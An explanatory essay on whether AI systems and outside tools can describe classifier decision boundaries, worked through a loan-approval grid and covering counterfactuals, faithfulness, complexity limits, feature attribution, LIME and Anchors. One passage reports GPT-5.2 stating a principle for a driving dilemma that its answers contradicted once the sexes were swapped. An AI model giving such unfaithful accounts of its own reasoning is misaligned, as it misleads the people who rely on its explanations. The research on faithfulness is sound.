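# Can AI systems describe their own decision boundaries in terms people understand?

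## What a decision boundary is and what counts as describing it

A classifier is a system that sorts each input into exactly one of a fixed set of classes, so mathematically it is a function. A lender's model that approves or refuses loan applications is a classifier, and so is a language model when it must answer a question with yes or no. A classifier's decision boundary is the dividing line, in the space of possible inputs, between those that get one decision and those that get another.

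When a classifier learns from data, the values of its parameters determine its decision boundary, and nobody specifies it directly. A neural network may have millions or billions of parameters, so anyone who wants to know where the boundary runs needs a description of it. The question is whether the system itself, or a tool applied to it, can describe the boundary accurately in words, rules or pictures that people can use.

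A network computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, formally define the boundary between two classes as the set of inputs where arbitrarily small changes can switch the decision between them. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses a simpler criterion, placing the boundary where the scores of two classes are equal. The definitions are nearly equivalent for a yes-or-no classifier. With three or more classes they can differ, because two classes may tie for second place while a third wins, and small enough changes to such an input don't change the decision.

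### A lender with a hundred possible applicants

Suppose a lender's model takes in two facts about an applicant, income and debt, each a whole number from 1 to 10. It approves when income minus debt is at least 3. That makes 100 possible applicants, or cells in a grid. The model approves nobody with an income of 3 or less, one cell at income 4, two at income 5, and so on up to seven at income 10, which adds up to 28. On this grid the boundary is a staircase running between approved and refused cells. (If income and debt could take any value, it would be the straight line on which income exceeds debt by exactly 3.)

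A decision condition is a statement of when a system makes a given decision. For example, "approves if income minus debt is at least 3" is an exact condition. An outsider who doesn't know the formula might try simpler conditions, with a separate threshold for each feature. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) formally defines two measures that help to judge such conditions. Precision is the share of inputs meeting the condition that get the stated decision. Coverage is the share of all inputs that meet the condition.

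| Condition for approval | Cells that meet it | Approved among them | Precision | Coverage | Correct predictions out of 100, if the reader expects refusal everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income at least 8 and debt at most 5 | 15 | 15 | 100% | 15% | 87 |
| Income at least 7 and debt at most 5 | 20 | 19 | 95% | 20% | 90 |
| Income at least 7 | 40 | 22 | 55% | 40% | 76 |
| Income minus debt at least 3 | 28 | 28 | 100% | 28% | 100 |

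Precision alone is easy to get. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, point out that a rule so specific that only one case fits it is perfectly precise and useless. "Income exactly 9 and debt exactly 2" is such a rule here, and it covers 1% of cases. They also count the reader's effort against a rule, since a long condition is harder to understand and apply.

The last column of the table shows how well each condition describes the whole boundary, which precision and coverage do not. "Income at least 8 and debt at most 5" is never wrong about the applicants it covers, but it gives no information about the other 85, of whom the model approves 13. A reader who takes it for the whole policy gets those 13 wrong. The looser condition with income at least 7 has lower precision but describes the whole boundary slightly better, with 10 errors: one false approval (income 7,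 debt 5) and nine missed approvals. "Income at least 7" on its own helps little, since it gets 76 cells right and predicting refusal for everyone already gets 72.

These figures also depend on who applies. *Anchors* defines its measures relative to a distribution of inputs, and the table treats all 100 cells as equally likely. If nobody with a debt above 5 applied, the precision of "income at least 7" would rise from 55% to 95% without any change to the model. A stated precision is therefore of little use unless it was calculated on inputs similar to the ones the reader cares about.

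The vocabulary of the description also matters. If rules can only set a separate threshold for each feature, an exact description of the lender's model takes seven rules joined by "or", one for each step of the staircase. If a rule can compare income with debt, one line is enough. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018) sets out a range of such rule languages, from plain thresholds to rules that relate features to one another. Richer languages can fit a complicated model more closely but may be harder for computers to reason with.

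### One applicant or the whole boundary

The conditions in the table are all attempts to describe the model's general policy, but an applicant usually wants to know why the model made a particular decision in their case. A description that holds only near one input is called local, and one that holds for the whole input space is called global. Local descriptions may be possible where global ones aren't. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that a boundary can be arbitrarily complex overall and still be simple near most inputs, because a model whose boundary was complex around every training example would probably have memorised its data and would do badly on new cases. Their argument applies to well-trained models, and it makes local simplicity highly likely but not guaranteed.

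Koriche and Bounia (2026) quantify the distinction in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*. They choose a small set of features and calculate the probability that an applicant gets the same decision as a randomly drawn applicant with the same values on those features. The probability for a single applicant measures how well the features explain that decision, and the average over all applicants measures how well they explain the model. They want the set to be small because, according to the psychological research they cite, people can typically handle only four or five interacting variables at once.

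Suppose an explanation of a decision in the lender's grid cites only income. For an applicant with income 2, the probability is 100%, because the model refuses everyone at that income. For a refused applicant with income 5 and debt 4, it is 80%, and for anyone with income 8, it is 50%. The average over the grid is 72%, compared with about 60% for two applicants drawn with no feature in common. So "your income decided it" is an excellent explanation for some applicants and close to worthless for others, and applicants can't tell from the wording which kind they have received.

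The persistent weakness of local descriptions is that readers can't tell how far they apply. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in *Anchors* from a model that judged whether film reviews were positive. A method that scores single words suggested that "not" made the model more likely to judge a review positive. This was true for sentences similar to the one being explained, where "not" appeared with "bad". A reader who applied it to a sentence with "not" and "good" would have expected the opposite of the word's actual effect.

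A local description can also be an example. A counterfactual explanation, for instance, is a changed version of the input that is said to reverse the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduced the idea to the debate on automated decisions with a loan applicant who earned £30,000 and would have got the loan at £45,000. An explanation like this identifies one point on the other side of the boundary without describing how the model works.

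Whether it marks the right point is something anyone with access to the model can test. A counterfactual is valid if it does reverse the decision when the model judges it afresh. For a language model that means a new conversation, as Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, insist, since the earlier answer might otherwise sway the new one. It is minimal if it changes the input no more than the reversal needs. Consider again the refused applicant with income 5 and debt 4:

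- Income 7, debt 4 is valid and minimal. The difference is now exactly 3.
- Income 10, debt 1 is valid but excessive. The model approves, but then it would approve almost anyone near that corner of the grid, so the applicant learns very little about where the line is.
- Income 6, debt 4 is invalid. The difference is 2, and an applicant who got the raise and reapplied would meet a second refusal.

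Mayne and colleagues measure the excess with Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averages the results. The move to income 7 has a distance of about 0.11 and the move to the corner about 0.44, so the corner overshoots by 0.33, or a third of the grid's span. The researchers could compute this for real language models because they built small grids like this one and collected each model's decision in every cell. The models often misjudged their own boundaries.

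"Minimal" always means minimal under some measure of distance. Under Gower's distance, the applicant has two other counterfactuals that are just as close: income 6 with debt 3, and income 5 with debt 2. By straight-line distance on the grid, income 6 with debt 3 is the closest. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of measure open and suggest that several different counterfactuals may help more than the nearest one. That suggestion seems right to me, because someone who can pay off debt but can't get a raise needs a counterfactual that changes only debt.

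### Who writes the description

A description of a boundary can come from the model itself, a tool, or a second model. A self-explanation is a model's own account of its decision, such as a language model's answer when a user asks why it refused an application. The lender's formula can't explain itself because it outputs only approvals and refusals.

Some tools submit many altered applications to the system, record its decisions and fit a simple model to them. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2018) describes the local version of this model as a comprehensible predictor that mimics the opaque one. Other tools inspect the network's internal activity.

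The approach that uses a second model is newer. In *Pando* (2026), one language model receives a target model's decisions on ten inputs and, in some conditions, the output of an inspection tool. It then writes a decision rule in ordinary language. Another language model applies that rule to the remaining inputs, and the score is how often its predictions match the target's decisions.

It matters who writes the description, because a model and an outside observer have different evidence. The observer has the model's inputs and outputs. A model describing itself might also draw on information about its internal state that the observer can't reach, which researchers call privileged access. Researchers disagree about whether models have it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that models' own explanations helped predict their behaviour more than other models'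 explanations did. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models on data about themselves and about each other, and found no such advantage. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other learned to predict its own.

### Faithful, plausible and useful for prediction

A description of a model is faithful if it matches what the model does or what produces its decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

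The lender could easily produce one like that, such as "Refused because income is below 7." This sounds like an ordinary lending policy and matches the model's decisions for 54 of the 60 applicants below that income, but it leaves out debt. The applicant with income 5 and debt 4 could get approved by paying off two units of debt.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues found something similar in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In a driving dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model's answer was to stay on course, and its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal, but its answer changed to swerving when the researchers swapped the sexes.

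"Faithful" can refer to two standards. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, count an explanation as faithful if it accurately describes the model's behaviour on a wide range of held-out inputs. For Jacovi and Goldberg, it must accurately describe the reasoning process behind the decision. An explanation can meet the first standard and fail the second, because different processes can yield the same decisions. A second lender's model might store a list of the 28 approved cells and look each applicant up. "Income minus debt at least 3" fits both lenders' models, but only the first model subtracts. The two models agree on every applicant in the grid, but they might disagree about an applicant with income 12, who is outside it. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that their own test has this limit, since a model that seems to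 look for the word "lizard" could be looking for either "lizard" or a made-up word that never appeared in the inputs.

Simulatability is how well an observer who has a description can predict the model's decisions on other inputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) separates forward simulation from counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, the observer gets an input with its explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, which is closer to asking about the boundary, the observer has seen one decision explained and predicts the output when the input changes.

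Simulatability depends on the reader as much as on the description. A complete printout of a network's parameters is perfectly faithful, but no person could predict a single decision from it. Readers can also score well without using the description. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) used language models in place of human readers and found that, on several datasets, they predicted more than 70% of a classifier's decisions without any explanation, apparently by solving the classification task themselves. A description should therefore be judged by how much it improves the reader's predictions. In the lender's grid, 76 correct cells is only four more than a reader could get without a description.

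Testing whether an explanation helps people with their task is different from testing whether it describes how the model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust decisions with highlighted punctuation and would do better at their task, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model decides.

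### What people want descriptions for

Which of these tests matters most depends on the use. Someone who wants to contest a decision, or to get a different one next time, needs to know what would have changed it. If the lender has recorded a debt of 4 and the true figure is 2, a correct condition shows the applicant that the mistake cost them the loan. An invalid counterfactual could hide this. (Lawyers dispute how far European data protection law obliges anyone to provide such an explanation.)

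People who work with a system need to know when to rely on it. A loan officer who knew that the model considers only income and debt would override its refusal of an applicant with large savings. For that purpose, a rough global description may be more useful than a perfect account of one case.

An implausible description can be valuable to developers and auditors, who look for faults before a system goes into use. Pedreschi and colleagues describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. "It's a wolf because of the snow" accurately describes how the classifier decided, even though snow is a poor reason to call an animal a wolf. Testing it on more photographs from the same collection would probably have missed the fault, because snow and wolves tended to appear together in them.

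## What mathematics says about short and accurate descriptions

The length of an exact description depends on its vocabulary. The lender's model can be described in one sentence using the difference between income and debt, but it takes seven rules if income and debt have separate thresholds. Those rules are "income at least k and debt at most k − 3" for every k from 4 to 10.

At least seven rules are necessary, because each of the seven applicants who only just qualify needs a separate rule. These applicants have income 4 with debt 1, income 5 with debt 2, and so on up to income 10 with debt 7. If a single rule covered two of them, such as income 5 with debt 2 and income 8 with debt 5, it would also cover income 5 with debt 5, because it treats the features separately. The model refuses that applicant. The same thing happens with any other pair, since the lower income combined with the higher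 debt always gives a difference below 3. If incomes and debts ran up to 100, the same argument would give 97 rules, but the sentence about the difference would be no longer.

A reader who tolerates some errors can use a shorter description. The best single rule (income at least 6 and debt at most 5) predicts 91 of the 100 decisions correctly. The best pair (income at least 5 and debt at most 3, or income at least 8 and debt at most 6) predicts 95. Each extra rule after that corrects the prediction for only one more applicant.

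Parity is much harder to describe with a short list of conditions. A classifier computes parity if it answers yes exactly when an odd number of its n yes-or-no features are true. Suppose the description must be a list of "and" conditions, such as "A is true and B is false", where meeting any one of them means yes. If a condition omits a feature, flipping that feature changes the correct answer, but the input still meets the condition. In an exact list, every condition must therefore mention all n features, so it fits just one input. Half of the 2ⁿ possible inputs have an odd count, so the list needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ conditions, or 512 for ten features. A reader with half of that list would still get a quarter of all inputs wrong. However, a flowchart whose branches can rejoin needs only 19 question boxes for the same ten features, because it only has to track whether the count so far is odd.

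Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, prove a general result about vocabularies. They start with a set of simple yes-or-no tests and ask how deep a decision tree built from those tests must be to approximate a classifier. For sufficiently simple sets of tests, there are only three possibilities:

- For some distributions of inputs, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the classifier.
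- Trees can get as close as anyone likes, but no limit on their depth holds for all distributions.
- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

If income and debt could take any value, a tree that uses a separate threshold for each would put the lender's model in the middle group. These thresholds form a staircase that can follow a sloping line very closely, but it needs more steps as applicants get closer to the line. If the tree can also compare income with debt, one question is enough to match the model exactly. The theorem shows whether a small tree exists but doesn't give a method for finding it.

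The length of an explanation also depends on the reader's vocabulary. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) splits this length into an objective part for the explanation's structure and a subjective part for interpreting its basic terms. "Income minus debt" has a simple structure and terms most adults know, but a short formula full of unfamiliar terms would be hard for them to interpret.

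### Why an exact description may have to be long

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) measures descriptions by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the same outputs. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant. Rao proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. This follows almost immediately from the definition, because an explanation that matched the model on every input would have the same shortest program and therefore the same complexity.

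This is less discouraging than it sounds, because the length of an exact description depends on the complexity of the model's behaviour, which may have little to do with its number of parameters. A network with a billion parameters that had learned exactly the lender's rule would have a one-line description. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable in general, so no one can use the theorem to work out how long an exact description of a particular network would have to be.

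Rao also shows that, for functions whose output changes at no more than a fixed rate, the complexity of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of input features but only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. Adding features therefore increases complexity much more than demanding more accuracy does. Explanations that need to hold only in one region can be much simpler than global ones.

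Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring the model's performance into the trade-off. They call an explanation completely faithful if someone could use it to compute the model's output probabilities for any input, as precisely as they liked. Then they prove an inequality, which holds up to small terms:

*model's average surprise at the right output + length of the explanation ≥ average complexity of the right output, given the input*

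The outputs of a model that performs well closely match the right ones, so if the right outputs are complex, an accurate explanation of the model must be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete.

The inequality constrains a chatbot much more than a lender's classifier. A very short program can print "approve" or "refuse", so for a single yes-or-no decision the right-hand side is only a few bits and the bound rules out almost nothing. For essays or images, the right-hand side can be enormous. The result therefore leaves open whether a particular decision boundary has a short exact description.

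### The cost of finding a short reason

Even if a short description exists, finding it may take too long. Much of the theory on this concerns sufficient reasons, which are sets of the input's feature values that guarantee a decision whatever values the other features take. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) develops a theory of such reasons for classifiers with yes-or-no features.

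In the lender's grid, "income 2" is a sufficient reason for refusal, and so is "debt 8", because no income in the grid is high enough to offset that debt. For the applicant with income 5 and debt 4, the shortest sufficient reason is both facts together. Like any rule that fits only one case, that reason doesn't show where the boundary lies.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer several questions about different kinds of model. The models take yes-or-no features and give yes-or-no answers. In the table, "polynomial" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

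| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of features to change to reverse the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set of feature values a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many of the inputs with these feature values get a yes? | #P-complete | Polynomial | #P-complete |

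Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of them (P = NP). The same is true of coNP-complete problems. #P-complete problems are the counting counterparts of NP-complete ones. Researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones and would remain hard even for a machine that could solve NP problems instantly.

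The smallest sufficient reason is easy to find for a linear model because each feature pushes the decision by a fixed amount. A program can rank the features by how strongly they support the decision and take them from the top until the rest can't reverse it. In a neural network, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others, so even checking a proposed reason may require searching a huge number of combinations of feature values. The smallest reason is also hard to find for decision trees, which is more surprising because many people treat them as the standard example of an interpretable system.

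The problem remains hard when the guarantee is relaxed. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, studied sets of features that preserve the decision with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, when the other features vary at random. Deciding whether a set of a given size exists is complete for the class NP^PP, which they describe as beyond the scope of conventional computing. Sampling makes it easy to estimate the probability for any one set, but there are too many sets to try. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features, for any α above zero. Returning all the features already achieves a factor of d, so this leaves almost no room for a useful guarantee.

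These results depend on unproved assumptions. The main results of Barceló and colleagues and of Wäldchen and colleagues assume P ≠ NP and related conjectures about complexity classes. They don't rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, which an OpenAI model refuted in October 2026. According to Aaronson (2026), the new algorithm's running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n) for n variables. With a million variables, that divides the exponent by only about four, and the time is still far from polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. Barceló and colleagues also prove that some deeper networks are harder to explain than shallower ones, but only by assuming that a series of classes called the W(Maj) hierarchy never collapses. This more specialised assumption needs care after the refutation, which doesn't settle it either way.

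All of these are worst-case results. They imply that no fast algorithm handles every network, including networks designed to encode a hard logic puzzle. Networks trained on loan data or photographs may be much easier, and Barceló and colleagues list their focus on worst cases as a limitation.

Practical results are mixed. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) computed provably sufficient explanations for medium-sized and large networks, and these were smaller and faster to compute than an earlier tool's. The explanations may not be the smallest possible, so the researchers also bounded how far their size could be from the minimum. The method in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) merges neurons that behave similarly and explains the smaller network, with a guarantee that the explanation also holds for the original. But in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026),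 a search for such explanations took hours, and the researchers switched to a different kind of solver.

Finding a reason can also be easier if it doesn't have to be the smallest one. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) distinguishes the smallest reason from one that merely contains no unnecessary features. For decision trees, finding a reason without unnecessary features takes polynomial time if the guarantee is absolute, but becomes NP-hard again if the guarantee is only probabilistic.

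Bassan and colleagues also found that global explanations can be easier to compute than local ones. In the lender's grid, for example, a randomly drawn applicant has a 28% chance of getting the same decision as the approved applicant with income 4 and debt 1. Among applicants with income 4 the chance falls to 10%, and with both features fixed it is 100%. Since adding a feature can make a local explanation worse, a program can't safely discard features one at a time. Averaged over all applicants, however, an extra feature never reduces the probability, so a single pass through the features is enough. They prove that this works in polynomial time even for neural networks, if the average is over a fixed dataset.

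This is consistent with Rao's finding that local explanations can be simpler, because a simple explanation may still be hard to find. The global explanations here are also only lists of features. "The model uses income and debt" is correct for the lender, but an applicant can't learn from it which combinations get approval.

### When scores for features mislead

Many popular tools use feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for its contribution to the model's output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods with two properties that designers often present as advantages. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output over a baseline set of comparison inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate functions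 of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties.

The theorem concerns what a user can infer from a feature's attribution about the model's behaviour near an input. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a score of 0.5 and the average over the baseline is 0.3. If income is the only feature, completeness forces its attribution to be 0.2. Near this applicant, one such model might give higher scores as income rises, while another gives lower scores. Both produce the same attribution as long as their outputs for distant incomes keep the average at 0.3. The applicant therefore can't infer from the attribution whether a raise would increase their score. Linearity extends the argument to several features, because the proof can use models that ignore all but one of them.

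Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models can combine any local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. Under these assumptions, no test that uses only the attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at telling two local behaviours apart.

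The guarantee covers every model in the class, so explanation methods could in principle do better on real networks. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the methods could tell if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Simpler local methods, including LIME, which fits a simple model near one input, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was near chance on images.

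There are several ways around the theorem. Attributions are reliable for linear models, and the model's gradient (its rate of change with respect to each feature) gives the right answer for extremely small changes to an input. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

The most general way around the theorem is to change the input and query the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect, with over 90% reliability and no false alarms, whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%. This assumes a limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. But querying the model answers the applicant's question directly. The theorem is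 therefore an obstacle to inferring a boundary from attribution scores, but it doesn't apply to counterfactuals that someone has tested on the model.

### Patterns that people cannot perceive

Income and debt already have names, but an image classifier starts from pixels and may rely on patterns people cannot see. The main evidence is adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier give a wrong answer.

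Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes often exploit patterns that do predict the right class. They call such patterns useful but non-robust, because a tiny alteration to the image can reverse them. To test the idea, they took images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, and altered each one slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class they had chosen. They then relabelled each image with that class. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled, with a dog labelled "cat", for example.

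When the researchers chose the new classes at random, a new classifier trained only on these images got 63.3% of ordinary test images right, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. In a second version, they always replaced a given class with the same other class, so what people could see in the images consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The classifier still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the invisible alterations.

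Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such patterns, nobody can expect explanations that are both faithful and meaningful to people. The boundary may have a short description in the network's own features but no short one in human words. An explanation that mentions only ears and tails would then be plausible but leave out part of what determines the network's decision.

Other researchers largely accepted the experiment but disputed how broadly it applies. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), initially sceptical groups replicated and extended the findings. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that exploit no useful pattern, so some adversarial examples may simply be errors. They also cite Gabriel Goh's finding that visible features could account for a small part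 of the accuracy in the random-label version. That can't explain the 43.7%, because the visible features in that version pointed to the wrong labels.

The patterns may also be less alien than they seem. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give an adversarial image, and they did well above chance for most images. Choosing from a list is much easier than describing a pattern, so this is only weak evidence that people could put the boundary into words.

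Robust training addresses the problem by changing the model. During training, a program searches for the small change to each input that most increases the classifier's error, then trains the classifier on the changed input. This makes the classifier less likely to rely on fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues prove, in a simplified mathematical setting, that robust training can bring a classifier's gradient closer to the direction that separates the two classes. Their result is consistent with earlier observations that the gradients of robust models look more meaningful to people.

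Robust training can lower accuracy, because the classifier gives up patterns that help it predict. Ilyas and colleagues show that some tasks nevertheless allow a classifier to be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. But robust training produces a different classifier with a different boundary. To describe a classifier already in use, people may need new words for the patterns it relies on.

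## Rules and counterfactuals computed by outside tools

Finding the shortest exact reason for a network's decision can take too long to be feasible, so practical tools use approximations. They run many inputs through the network and use its outputs to build a short rule, a set of weights or an example from the other side of the boundary. Most of these tools don't need access to the network's parameters.

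### A tree that imitates a network

In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented a tool called TREPAN. It grows a decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions about the input, that imitates a trained network:

1. The network classifies all the training examples, and its answers replace the original labels.
2. TREPAN looks for the branch where another question would help most. It multiplies the share of inputs that reach each branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
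3. It generates extra inputs that would reach that branch, until it has at least 1,000, and gets the network's decisions on them. Then it picks the question that best separates the classes. A question can have the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?"
4. It stops when every branch almost certainly contains one class, or when the tree reaches a size limit (15 questions in the experiments).

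Suppose the tree's first question about the 100 applicants in the lender's grid is whether income is at least 7. The lender approves 6 of the 60 applicants below that level, so refusing them all gives 6 errors. It approves 22 of the other 40, so approving them all gives 18 errors. TREPAN would therefore split the higher-income group next. Splitting it by whether debt is at most 5 cuts its errors from 18 to 4, and the tree then matches the lender on 90 of the 100.

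Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets. On examples held back from training, its trees gave the same answer as the networks 95.9% of the time for congressional voting records, 94.1% for heart disease, and 92.4% and 85.7% for two tasks with DNA sequences. TREPAN's trees were also more accurate than trees trained directly on the data. For heart disease, they were 81.8% accurate, compared with 71.0% for trees from a standard program and 84.5% for the networks. In one of the DNA tasks, TREPAN used 10 questions and the standard program used 155.

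The researchers judged how comprehensible the trees were by counting questions and symbols, which doesn't show that anyone could use them. Agreement with the network is an average, so it can hide where the errors are. In the lender's grid, the small tree's ten errors all concern applicants whose income exceeds their debt by 2 to 5, close to the line at 3. Someone who narrowly missed approval is much more likely to get a wrong answer from the tree than someone who fell far short.

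Another weakness is that TREPAN draws each feature's value separately when it generates inputs. As a result, it can fit the tree to the network's outputs for impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

Agreement with the original model is also the test when a language model writes the rule, as in *Pando*.

### A straight line near one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave up on describing the whole boundary. Their tool, LIME, explains one decision by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour nearby. To explain why a classifier put a text in a certain class, LIME deletes random sets of words, records the classifier's score for each altered text, and looks for the simple model g that minimises

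*Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)*

Here f(z) is the classifier's score for an altered text z, and g(z) is the simple model's estimate of it. The weight π(z) shrinks as z gets less similar to the original, so errors on close variants count most. The term Ω(g) penalizes complexity, in practice by limiting the explanation to a fixed number of words. For photographs, LIME greys out patches of the image instead of deleting words.

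An outside tool's explanation can expose a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME, one such tool, showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

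A version for numbers is easy to work out for the refused applicant with income 5 and debt 4. Take the 25 applicants whose income and debt are each within 2 of those values, and weight them equally. The lender approves six of them, and the best linear fit is

*score = 0.24 + 0.16 × (income − 5) − 0.16 × (debt − 4)*

If a score of at least 0.5 means approval, this formula reproduces all 100 of the lender's decisions, because this boundary is a straight line. But a user who sees only the two weights learns that income helps as much as debt hurts, and doesn't learn where the line is.

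The weights also depend on what counts as nearby. Fitting the whole grid leaves the line in the same place but roughly halves both weights, to 0.085. For an applicant with income 5 and debt 8, the lender refuses all 25 neighbours, so both weights are zero and neither feature seems to matter. Wachter and colleagues raise this as a general objection to local models. They found that estimates of a variable's importance could vary widely even when the classifier had only one variable, and they doubt that ordinary people could interpret such models safely.

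Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two other limits of LIME. Switching patches of an image on and off can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone covers the whole picture. If the boundary bends sharply even close to the input, no linear explanation will be faithful. They say LIME can measure how well its linear model fits the altered inputs and could report this to the user.

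### A rule with a required precision

Two years later, the same researchers published Anchors, which replaces the line with an if-then rule. The rule must apply to the input being explained, and its precision must reach a chosen threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%. Among the rules that qualify, the tool searches for the one with the widest coverage.

There are too many possible rules to check them all, so the search starts with an empty rule that applies to everything and adds one condition at a time. At each stage, it estimates the precision of the candidate rules by sampling inputs that meet them, uses most of its queries on the ones that are hardest to rank, and keeps the ten best. With the researchers' settings, a rule qualifies when the samples show with 95% confidence that its precision is high enough.

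On the lender's grid, exact counting can replace the sampling. For the refused applicant with income 5 and debt 4, the empty rule has a precision of 72%, since the lender refuses 72 of the 100 applicants. The best single condition is "income at most 5", which is right for 47 of the 50 applicants it covers, or 94%. This is just short of the threshold, so the search has to add a second condition.

| Rule for refusal | Cells that meet it | Refused among them | Precision | Coverage |
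|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income at most 5 and debt at least 2 | 45 | 44 | 97.8% | 45% |
| Income at most 6 and debt at least 3 | 48 | 47 | 97.9% | 48% |
| Income at most 7 and debt at least 4 | 49 | 48 | 98.0% | 49% |
| Income at most 8 and debt at least 4 | 56 | 53 | 94.6% | 56% |

The winning rule is "income at most 7 and debt at least 4", which is 98% precise. (A search that kept only the most precise candidate at each stage would have started from "income at most 5" and could never have covered more than 45%.) The rule's single error is the applicant with income 7 and debt 4, whom the lender approves. The refused applicant would have the same income and debt after a raise of two units, so the rule is wrong about one of that applicant's shortest routes to a loan.

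Rules for different applicants can also contradict each other. For an approved applicant with income 9 and debt 2, the rule "income at least 7 and debt at most 5" has 95% precision, and no qualifying rule has greater coverage. Someone with income 7 and debt 4 meets both this rule and the refusal rule. Ribeiro and colleagues expect such conflicts to be rare and suggest warning the user when one occurs.

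The evaluation of Anchors used a program to apply each explanation to new cases, across three datasets and three kinds of model. Predictions from the rules matched the model's between 93.4% and 99.7% of the time. Predictions from LIME's linear explanations matched between 65.7% and 81.0% of the time when the program applied them to every case, however different from the one being explained. A study with human readers also favoured the rules. However, the rules covered only a minority of cases, from 28.6% down to 1.1% for a neural network that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested. Several rules together can cover many more. For another model on the same data, a typical rule covered 4.8% of cases, but ten well-chosen ones covered about half.

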